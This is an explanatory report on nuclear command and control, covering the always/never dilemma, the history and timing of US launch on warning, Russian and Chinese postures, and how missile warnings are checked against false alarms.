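# Nuclear command and control under time pressure: safeguards against mistaken launch, and the effect of AI decision aids

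## What a nuclear command system must do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors, links and facilities that a country's leaders use to control its nuclear forces. It includes the satellite that detects a missile launch, the conference call where officers brief a president about it, the coded message that orders a submarine to fire, and the lock that keeps a bomb unusable until someone enters the right code. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) counted fourteen with NC3 systems and found no common standard of performance among them. Most of what outsiders know in detail is about the United States, which publishes handbooks and doctrine on the subject.

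The American system was built piece by piece. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of radar stations around the Arctic Circle to spot Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and those radars could not detect it. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s, and the last major upgrade came in the 1980s (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). By some estimates the American system now comprises 250 separate systems, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

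General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with those forces in 27 months. He said he could not really explain why, because his predecessors had built the system about fifty years earlier along several different paths.

### Five functions

US doctrine separates nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out the five functions that the whole arrangement has to perform:

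- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Before people may work with nuclear weapons, for instance, officials check their security record, health and qualifications, interview them, and keep re-evaluating them afterwards.
- Planning: writing and revising the plans for using nuclear weapons. Planners may give one target to both a missile and a bomber, so that at least one weapon is likely to get there.
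- Situation monitoring: gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. An infrared satellite picks up the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then follow its path.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that come before any decision to use the weapons. An emergency conference connects the president with the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
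- Force direction: putting the decision into effect, including a decision to stop. An E-6B aircraft can relay the president's order to submarines at sea.

Cortino and Murphy expect these functions to blur together in a crisis, as the same few people try to work out quickly what is happening and what to do about it. In the United States, the fourth function rests with the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the president has sole authority to order nuclear use, and that military advisers must then transmit the order.

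The fifth function depends heavily on where the weapon is. An ICBM crew is easy to reach in peacetime, but the silo's location is fixed, so an enemy can target it in advance. Leaders may fear losing the missile unless they fire it before the attack lands, which is the reasoning behind launch on warning. A submarine carrying submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) can wait because it is very hard to find, but orders must still be able to reach it after an attack, when the transmitters may be gone. Most radio signals also penetrate sea water poorly. Bombers are vulnerable on their runways and may need hours of preparation, so they need enough notice to get airborne. Unlike ballistic missiles, they can turn back after launching on a warning, so they also need a second message telling them whether to go on. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*,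 a chapter of its nuclear handbook, accordingly has planners treat alert levels, preparation times and flight times separately for each system.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the standard statement of the central problem in NC3, the always/never dilemma, in his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off or be used otherwise. Many measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet.

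Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives two opposing examples of how leaders can control nuclear weapons. They can authorize lower-level commanders in advance to use the weapons, which speeds the response to an attack but leaves fewer approvals between a weapon and its use. Or they can supervise every step of readying and firing, which guards against unwanted use but slows the response, giving an enemy who strikes first a better chance of destroying the arsenal or killing the leadership.

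Practitioners have a pair of terms for the two sides. Positive control covers the measures that ensure a valid launch order arrives and takes effect. Negative control covers the measures that prevent launch or detonation without one. (Official US documents sometimes use "positive control" more broadly, to include keeping physical custody of the weapons.)

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives numerical targets for negative control. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident such as a plane crash, before the enabling signals, the limit is one in a million per event. *Nuclear Surety* also distinguishes safety, which concerns how parts fail, from reliability, which concerns whether they work. For safety, designers prefer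 passive features, such as a component that breaks early in a fire and leaves the weapon inoperable. Negative control continues in wartime, when U.S. Air Force doctrine still applies its weapon safety rules.

Positive control is also measured numerically, though most of the figures are secret. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that his institute obtained under freedom-of-information law. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews receive a valid emergency action message (the coded launch order) and do everything needed to commit the weapon. The period measured runs from transmission of the message through decoding and authentication to the weapon's release. Strategic Command also grades individual links. For the radio connection between airborne launch-control aircraft and the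 missile fields, it rates 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything under 96% as unacceptable.

Hayes objects that when Strategic Command calculates the chance that a weapon reaches its target, it leaves out the chance that the crew receives and acts on the order. If a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and acts on the order 85% of the time (his illustrative values), the combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. He also argues, drawing on work by Ashton Carter in the 1980s, that peacetime tests are a poor guide to wartime performance. Under attack, links would fail and perhaps recover, and operators would try to improvise around the damage, even though the authentication rules exist to stop people improvising with nuclear weapons. Both points seem right. Hayes also suggests that inflated figures make presidents readier to use the weapons, but the instruction itself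 offers no evidence for that.

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, later added a third demand to "always" and "never", that civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. A state could satisfy the first two by handing all authority to its generals, but then every launch would be properly authorised without an elected leader having chosen it. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, gave reason for this worry in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviet Union massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance, can protect "always" against the loss of the president, but Feaver and Geers judge that it weakens both "never" and civilian control.

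States also settle the conflict at different times. Arceneaux sorts them by whether lower-level commanders gain the ability to fire in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. As of 2023, he placed North Korea in the early-crisis group and China in the late-crisis group. Under the early-crisis arrangement, leaders loosen their controls just as information gets worse and the other side is watching for signs of an attack, a danger that isn't apparent in peacetime.

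### Three kinds of wrongful launch

"Never" covers three quite different events.

| Kind | Who acts | What fails | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental launch | Nobody orders it | A component, or the handling of a weapon | Engineering that fails safe, and careful procedures |
| Unauthorised launch | People without the authority to order it | Obedience, or physical control of the weapon | Locks, codes kept elsewhere, two-person rules, screening |
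| Mistaken launch | The proper authority | The information or the judgement behind the order | Better checks on warnings, and more time |

The middle row includes rogue officers, but Arceneaux also counts a commander who is about to be overrun by enemy troops and fires without asking. The third kind is often called "inadvertent" in the literature, which is confusing because official documents also use that word for accidental detonations of weapons.

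A safeguard against one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent another. Two-person rules do not keep a short circuit in a burning aircraft from detonating a weapon, and a second warning sensor does not stop a crew that has decided to fire without authorization. In a mistaken launch, the president orders a response to an attack that does not exist. The locks open as designed and the crews act correctly, because the president is entitled to give the order and the authentic message passes every check the system can make.

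This last kind has historically had the least engineering attention. Davis, who worked on nuclear strategy at the Pentagon during the Cold War, argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019) that an authorised decision also has to be legitimate, rational and well informed. He says most of the effort on NC3 has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides, and quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who described the launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

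### What a second approval would cost

One remedy is to require a second official to approve any launch. In an invented example, 95 in 100 orders lead to a launch when only one approval is needed. This rate is the same for a real attack and a false alarm, because the codes work the same way in both cases and the crews cannot tell which it is. If a second approval is required, there is a 0.90 chance after a real attack that the second official is alive, reachable in time and willing to agree, and a 0.20 chance that this person agrees after a false warning.

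| | One approval | Two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Order after a real attack leads to launch | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| Order after a false warning leads to launch | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 |

Mistaken launches fall by four-fifths. The failure rate of justified orders nearly triples, from 5% to 14.5%.

Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often each kind of order arises and how bad each failure is. If a failed retaliation and a mistaken launch were equally bad, the rule would do more good than harm whenever mistaken orders were more than one-eighth as likely as justified ones, because (1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125. Many people would call the mistaken launch worse, since it starts a nuclear war where there was none, and giving it more weight lowers the threshold. This calculation leaves out the rule's effect on deterrence. An enemy who expects retaliation to fail may be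 more willing to attack, so the rule could make real attacks more frequent.

The result also depends heavily on whether the second official makes an independent judgment. If this person sees the same false picture on the same screens and agrees whenever reachable, the 0.20 becomes 0.90. The rule then blocks justified and mistaken orders at the same rate, which makes it close to useless as a filter. The other number, the chance of reaching a willing official after a real attack, depends on time. It may be low with missiles minutes away and close to 1 when a president has days to consider striking first. This is presumably part of the appeal of Davis's narrower proposal, which would require independent assent, for example from congressional leaders or the Secretary of Defense, only for first use that Congress had not already agreed to.

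### Three aims in conflict

A nuclear command system has to pursue survivability (enough weapons, leaders and communication links outlast an attack), reliable retaliation, and protection against wrongful launch. Improving one often weakens another. A submarine that hides well is harder to reach with an order. The E-6B aircraft can launch Minuteman III missiles, America's silo-based ICBMs, if their ground control centres are lost, which makes retaliation more reliable but adds another place from which a launch can start. Command posts that survive an attack are useful only if they can still communicate. The United States keeps an E-4B, a flying command centre for the president, ready to take off within minutes, but the Department of Defense expects nuclear effects to disrupt some communications for minutes to hours.

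Time pressure comes from weakness in the first aim. If leaders doubt that they or their missiles would survive an attack, they can make retaliation reliable only by ordering it early, before they can be sure the attack is real. They can wait to see whether anything lands if they trust their submarines and the communication links to them.

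## From missile detection to launch order, minute by minute

American planners in the late 1950s doubted that their land-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack. One option was to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever was left, but military planners found that wholly unacceptable. Another was pre-emption, striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming. Burr explained in *Launch on Warning* (2001) that such intelligence was unlikely to be available and that the growth of Soviet missile forces also made pre-emption less practical. After a 1963 briefing that put American casualties at 30 million, President Kennedy remarked that pre-emption was "not possible for us". The remaining option was to launch American missiles while the Soviet missiles were still in the air.

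### Why the United States adopted launch on warning

Launching on warning requires sensors that detect an attack early and missiles that can launch quickly. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientific adviser to President Eisenhower, told him that infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, early enough to fire American missiles before the Soviet ones hit them. Warning radars gave about 15 minutes' notice in the early 1960s, and satellites raised that to nearly 30 in the early 1970s. The Air Force began placing a faster-launching missile, the Minuteman, in silos in October 1962. According to Burr, its solid fuel allowed a launch within seconds, while earlier liquid-fueled missiles could take up to 15 minutes.

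The motive for launching on warning also grew stronger around 1970, when officials feared that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles and so be able to destroy the Minuteman silos. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a private institute, document the resulting argument inside the government. Paul Nitze, a veteran official then negotiating arms limits with Moscow, saw only a few options: build a force able to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move everything to submarines.

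Supporters of launching on warning mostly argued that it would deter an attack, because an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has little to gain. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought this would make a strike on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, also worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields to stop the Minutemen from taking off. They considered launching on warning the best military response, but politically unacceptable.

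Objections to launch on warning had begun by 1960, when the National Security Council's planning board noted that a president can recall bombers but not missiles, and that 15 minutes was hardly enough to assess a warning, decide and send an order. The board wanted a reliable alarm system that would report actual nuclear explosions. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. But according to a witness, he was furious when a general used launch on warning to justify a new satellite, and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

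False alarms worried the Nixon White House. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst there, said that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, and that the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Nitze called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis, although he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the country into it. In 1978, Pentagon analysts wrote that a president might be able to decide on retaliation in a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, shouldn't have to.

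The option entered the US nuclear war plan anyway, on 1 October 1979, as an attack using Minuteman missiles alone. William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House staff, urged his superiors to have it withdrawn. He doubted that the warning system could establish that the missile fields were under attack. He also pointed out that the option aimed largely at Soviet silos that would be empty by then. He added that its explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving in any larger strike a few minutes later. The point about empty silos seems especially strong because it holds even if the warning is perfect. Odom's boss probably did not pass his memo on. In the 1980s, planners added bombers and submarine missiles to the option.

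During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives. Strategic Air Command, however, used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation of the attack, but not for evidence of massive destruction.

### Blair's timetable

The most detailed public account of how such a launch would run comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who spent decades studying and criticising the practice. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) begins its timeline when Russia launches its missiles.

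| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust and alerts the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
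| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon's war room which option to carry out, and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The war room writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order; missile crews also set targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
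| 22 to 27 | ICBMs leave their silos in a pre-programmed sequence |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |
| 50 to 60 | American missile warheads strike Russia |

Bombers would begin to fire cruise missiles or drop bombs 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch.

Between minutes 9 and 10, the briefing has to cover what is coming, the president's options, how many people each would kill, and which one the commander recommends. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the secretary of defense and about ten other senior people should be on the line, but Blair notes that some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command may skip the formal conference and call the president directly, even on a mobile phone.

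The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. It goes to submarine, missile and bomber crews and the rest of the chain of command at the same time, and Strategic Command then retransmits it. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

To find how long the president has, work backwards from the first explosion at minute 27. The missiles need 5 minutes to get out of their silos. The crews need 2 minutes before that, and the war room needs 2 minutes to write and send the order. Giving the order and checking the president's identity takes about 1 minute more. The latest time for a decision is therefore

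27 − 5 − 2 − 2 − 1 = minute 17.

The president has heard the options by minute 10, which leaves 17 − 10 = 7 minutes.

This deadline applies only to the ICBMs. Submarines begin to fire at least five minutes after the first Russian warheads explode, and the bombers act hours later. The deadline is also soft. If the president decided at minute 20, the ICBMs would launch between minutes 25 and 30, so some would escape and others might be lost.

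### Why the estimates differ

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts put it at under 10 minutes. Much of the gap between these estimates and Blair's 7 minutes comes from when each count starts rather than from disagreement about the facts.

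The Congressional Research Service includes the time the president needs to absorb the information and go through the options. In Blair's timetable, that time starts with the briefing at minute 9, leaving 17 − 9 = 8 minutes, which fits the estimate. Lewis excludes the time spent finding out whether the attack is real. In Blair's timetable, radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. If the president waits for confirmation until minute 15, 17 − 15 = 2 minutes remain. Lewis may have used different figures for the individual steps, but estimates of 2 minutes and 7 minutes can both be right about the same attack. The lower figure is more useful for assessing the risk of a mistaken launch because it applies to a president who insists on the better evidence before deciding.

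Estimates differ on how long some steps take. In the 1970s, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas reported that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and execute a launch command, in addition to four minutes to decode messages and transmit it. Six minutes had once been enough, but the Air Force had set the interval at 11 so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. Blair replied that the 11-minute figure might have been right for the late 1960s, but that by his time as a launch officer crews needed three minutes at most. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

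These differences matter because the window is so small. If everything after the president's decision took 15 minutes rather than Blair's 10, the president would have 2 minutes instead of 7. Blair's figures are also an outsider's reconstruction of a best case, in which the president is reachable, the conference call works and nobody asks for anything to be repeated.

### Submarine, hypersonic and cruise missiles

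The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile fired from a submarine near the United States would arrive in about 15 minutes, compared with 30 for an ICBM, and one fired from very close in might take only 10. The steps Blair describes would still take just as long. The president would finish hearing the options after 10 minutes, and once the president decided, the first ICBM would leave its silo 5 minutes later and the last one 10 minutes later.

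| Time until first impact | Time to decide if all the ICBMs must get out | Time to decide if only the first must get out |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes (ICBM) | 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 | 27 − 10 − 5 = 12 |
| 15 minutes (submarine missile) | 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 | 15 − 10 − 5 = 0 |
| 10 minutes (submarine missile) | 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 | 10 − 10 − 5 = −5 |

If the incoming missiles take 15 minutes to arrive, the first American missile would launch just as the first warhead landed, even if the president decided instantly. The only way to gain time is to cut the steps before the decision, which establish whether the attack is real.

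Whether the president can still order a launch depends on what the submarine missiles hit. If they hit only bomber bases while slower ICBMs head for the silos, the president could still give the order after the first explosions. An adviser to a government committee made roughly this point in the early 1970s, when he counted about 20 minutes in which the president might launch on warning. If the missiles hit Washington and the command centres, there may be nobody left to give the order and no working link to carry it. In mid-1981 Pentagon officials studied an attack of this kind against American forces already on high alert. They found that the attacks on the command system would come 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface of the water. No combination of equipment and procedure was fast enough to assess the warning, decide and send the order in that time, so the officials rated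 the chance of an assured launch as "extremely low".

Launch on warning works best against a large ICBM attack from Russian territory, which gives the most notice. But it is least dependable against a sudden attack on the leadership, where the fear of losing the ability to retaliate is greatest.

Hypersonic glide vehicles could leave the president with less evidence and a similar deadline. A rocket lifts the vehicle, which then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, flying lower than a ballistic warhead and turning on the way. A satellite can still see the rocket at launch, so the first minute of Blair's timetable would stay much the same. But the Earth's curvature hides a low-flying object from ground radars for longer, and computers can't project its target from a simple arc. The confirmation due between minutes 10 and 15 might therefore come too late to help.

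Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. Launch on warning would not help against them, because it depends on detecting an attack before the missiles land.

### Having the option and relying on it

American officials have long claimed that the United States can launch on warning but does not depend on doing so. In 1975, RAND analysts wanted the Air Force to develop the capability so that no enemy could assume the missiles would still be in their silos when an attack arrived. They advised against announcing it, and did not think the survival of the ICBMs mattered enough to make retaliation depend on a decision to launch on warning. Later that year, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials agreed to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States would do so. President Reagan made this formal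 in a directive stating that it was US policy not "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners highly uncertain about the American response. The directive did require bombers to be ready to launch on warning, since they can turn back.

The United States does not need to launch before impact to keep weapons for retaliation, because its submarines should survive an attack on the silos. The stronger reason to decide early is that an attack could damage the command system. The Congressional Research Service considers this a more important reason to retaliate quickly than damage to the weapons. In Blair's timetable, the submarines fire after the first impacts but receive their order by about minute 20, while the transmitters still work. The public evidence is poor on how well those transmitters, and the leaders who use them, would survive an attack.

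Critics of prompt launch argue that without it a president would have to wait for better information, and that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Its defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait. They also doubt that anyone would mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out Russian attack today, and say that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Nothing compels a launch, but keeping the option credible means keeping the missiles ready and drilling the crews as though leaders intended to use it. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the option appeared in the war plan. Having the option also puts more pressure on a president who is told that the ICBMs will be destroyed in seven minutes.

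### The United States, Russia and China today

The United States has kept the ability to launch on warning since the Cold War. George W. Bush criticised the high alert level of American missiles as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but the National Security Archive finds that neither changed the posture. War plans probably now include both prompt and delayed responses, and the Congressional Research Service thinks prompt ones may no longer dominate. In August 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing its guidance on nuclear use to give the president more options for shorter-range weapons in a regional war. Newsbomb, citing the *Washington Times*, reported that the official policy on when the country would use nuclear weapons had not changed.

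The evidence on Russia is thinner. Soviet planners at first saw launch on warning as impractical because their sensors were too poor. Blair argued that it became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the sensors improved, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, denied in a 2019 article that the Soviet Union had such a posture. Launch speed alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because a fast launch can also be used to retaliate after absorbing an attack. US intelligence told President Carter that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Podvig describes a launch sequence of 2.5 to 3 minutes, with a 90-second pause and then 60 seconds to launch, that Soviet missiles could carry out after withstanding a nuclear strike. For present-day Russia, the National Security Archive relies mainly on remarks by Vladimir Putin in October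 2018, which it reads as strong evidence of a "counter-strike on warning" posture. It seems best to treat Russia as able to launch on warning, though how much it depends on doing so is uncertain.

**China.** China appears to be building the capability now. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) calls it "early warning counterstrike" and judges that China probably made progress towards it in 2024. The evidence covers most of the chain:

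- China launched two more satellites, probably carrying infrared sensors, in 2024 and early 2025. Its warning satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
- Several large ground radars can probably corroborate what the satellites detect.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled ICBMs of the DF-31 class.
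- In December 2024 it fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as a launch on warning would require.

Liang (2026) adds in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023. If the reported figures are right, China's first alert would arrive about as early as the American one in Blair's timetable. How long Chinese leaders would then take to decide is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot do the same subtraction for China. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising the procedure for the rest of the decade. It also reports that corruption in procurement led to silos with malfunctioning lids, a serious defect in a force that has to launch within minutes.

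Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that China is expanding its nuclear forces mainly because it fears that American weapons could destroy them on the ground and that missile defences could stop any missiles that survived. China has built some 320 silos since 2020. Because the silos can't move, China has the same reason to launch early that the United States had with its Minuteman fields in the 1970s.

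Beijing has neither confirmed nor explained any of this. A November 2025 white paper from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and describes its defence policy as "striking only after being attacked". The passage on nuclear policy says that China is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but does not mention launch on warning. It also describes command of the nuclear forces as highly centralised, with units acting only on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. Liang judges that the white paper does not go as far as confirming the Pentagon's claim.

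Launch on warning is compatible with a no-first-use pledge if an enemy's launch counts as the attack and the warning is correct. If China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first, even though its leaders believed they were keeping their pledge.

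## How a missile warning is checked

In Blair's timetable, American warning teams have three minutes after the first satellite detection to make their first report on whether North America is under attack. In that time they have to work out whether the satellite has really detected a missile, where it is heading, and whether any other sensor has detected it.

### From the satellite to the conference call

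*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) describes the American Defense Support Program satellites. They keep pace with the Earth's rotation, so each one always faces the same side of the planet. Each satellite spins once every 10.24 seconds to sweep its 6,000-element infrared detector across the view. Three minutes therefore allow about 17 looks at a suspicious hot spot, and movement between looks distinguishes a missile from a fire on the ground.

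In 2006, at least three of these satellites had most of the world's land in view at any moment. Two satellites watching the same exhaust plume from different angles can locate it in three dimensions. Strategic Command relies on this stereo coverage, according to the Nautilus Institute's analysis of a command instruction on missile warning.

The satellite can no longer track the missile once the missile's motor burns out, a few minutes into the flight. Ground radars then track the missile or its warheads by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes, which is precise enough to predict where they will land. These radars can't detect a missile below the horizon, so they can't track it until it climbs into view.

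The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. According to *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director calls the sensor sites to find out whether the detection is valid. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's war room opens a "Missile Display Conference" with the main command posts, and the director tells everyone on the line whether the launch threatens North America. Officers routinely did this for foreign launches, most of which were tests.

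If the threat is harder to dismiss, the war room convenes a Threat Assessment Conference. In March 1980 the Soviets launched a missile from a site in the Kuril Islands. The launch was not unusual, but the war room convened a conference because the "fan" of places the missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) told his boss at the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The president joins only if officers still think an attack may be under way.

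Software now does much of the early sorting. It classifies initial alerts against preset thresholds, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, who also write that in the United States an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's timetable, in which the teams report their confidence at minute 4 but radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. Two satellites may count as two systems, or the report at minute 4 may be provisional. Podvig calculates that satellites and radars would usually both have detected a Russian attack 20 to 25 minutes before impact, or between minutes 5 and 10 of a 30-minute flight. His times may be earlier than Blair's because he counts from when a radar could first detect the missile, and Blair from when people have confirmed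 it. On Blair's figures, the president's first briefing may rest on infrared evidence alone.

### What fools the sensors

Sunlight reflected off high clouds or a fire at an oil or gas plant can look like a launch to an infrared satellite, according to *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's study for RAND. Radars can also produce false alarms. One in Oregon misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile in October 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The sun can also interfere with radar signals, and Ryabikhin (2019) recalls in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that Russian software had trouble handling this for some time. Russian operators check radar detections against a catalogue of known space objects, which removes some false alarms.

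A radar can also stop detecting missiles during a nuclear attack. Slides by the physicist Theodore Postol, published by the Los Alamos Study Group (2022), show how X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 km up, and this ionised air would absorb the radar's signal.

Dual phenomenology means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. A real attack should show up on both, but something that causes a false alarm on one is unlikely to cause a false alarm on the other. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can trigger an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo, and a dead satellite can show up on radar but has no hot exhaust.

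Dual phenomenology can't help when the rocket is real and only its purpose is in doubt. A research rocket, a missile test and an American ICBM carrying a conventional warhead would all produce both heat and a radar echo. Barrett points out that even if Russia could see that there was only one ICBM, its leaders might fear a nuclear burst meant to disable their electronics. Dual phenomenology also doesn't help with faults in the computers that combine and display the sensor data. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts how officers recognised two American false alarms of that type, in 1979 and 1980, by going back to the raw sensor data.

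### How much agreement is worth

How likely is it that a warning is real? It depends on the sensors, but also on how likely an attack was before anyone saw the warning. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance that the warning is real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the prior chance of an attack, H is the chance that the sensor reports an attack if there is one, and F is the chance that it reports one if there isn't. The numerator is the chance of a true alarm, and the denominator is the chance of any alarm.

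An illustrative example uses windows of ten minutes. In peacetime the chance that an attack begins in any one window is 1 in 100 million. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 window out of 10,000, or about five times a year. For a single sensor,

(0.00000001 × 0.99) / (0.00000001 × 0.99 + 0.99999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%.

About one in 10,000 such warnings would be real. The sensor is good, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real warnings.

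If a second sensor with the same performance also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the rates multiply. H becomes 0.99², or 0.98, and F becomes 0.0001², or 1 in 100 million. Requiring both sensors to report an attack raises the share of attacks missed only from 1% to 2%, while reducing the false-alarm rate ten-thousandfold, to about one double false alarm in 1,900 years.

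| Illustrative chance that the attack is real | Peacetime (p = 1 in 100 million) | Crisis (p = 1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack, with no second sensor available | 0.01% | 50% |
| Two independent sensors both report an attack | 50% | 99.99% |
| One sensor reports an attack, the other is working and reports nothing | 0.0001% | 1% |

Nobody knows the value of p, and the error rates are not public, so these numbers are useful only for comparing cases. Even so, when two excellent sensors fully agree, a peacetime warning is still no more likely to be real than false.

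The result also depends heavily on the two sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a single fault could cause false warnings from both sensors in one window out of a million, or about once in 19 years. Such faults, known as common-cause failures, would be a hundred times more common than two separate errors at once, and the chance that a peacetime double warning is real would drop from 50% to about 1%. Improving either sensor on its own does almost nothing to prevent these failures.

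### The same signal in a crisis

In the table's right-hand column, the sensors are as good as before and only the prior has changed. If an attack really has become ten thousand times more likely, 99.99% is correct and leaders are right to be alarmed.

p is somebody's judgement, and it can be wrong. Suppose leaders believe that the chance of an attack in the next ten minutes is 1 in 10,000, but the other side does not intend to attack and the true figure is still 1 in 100 million. If both sensors report an attack, leaders will think it 99.99% certain when the actual probability is 50%. Barrett warns of such one-sided crises, in which only one country thinks there is a crisis, and gives the Soviet reaction to a 1983 NATO exercise as an example. Double false alarms need not be more frequent in such a period, but a leader who gets one no longer has the good reason to wait that he or she would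 have in peacetime.

False alarms may also become more frequent. Barrett models the path to a mistaken launch as a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause it. In calm periods, only fairly serious false alarms can start the sequence, because staff clear up the minor ones. For a crisis, he also counts minor ones that staff can't resolve before leaders must decide. For example, a strange reading that takes 20 minutes to explain is harmless on most days, but it becomes dangerous if the president has only seven minutes to decide.

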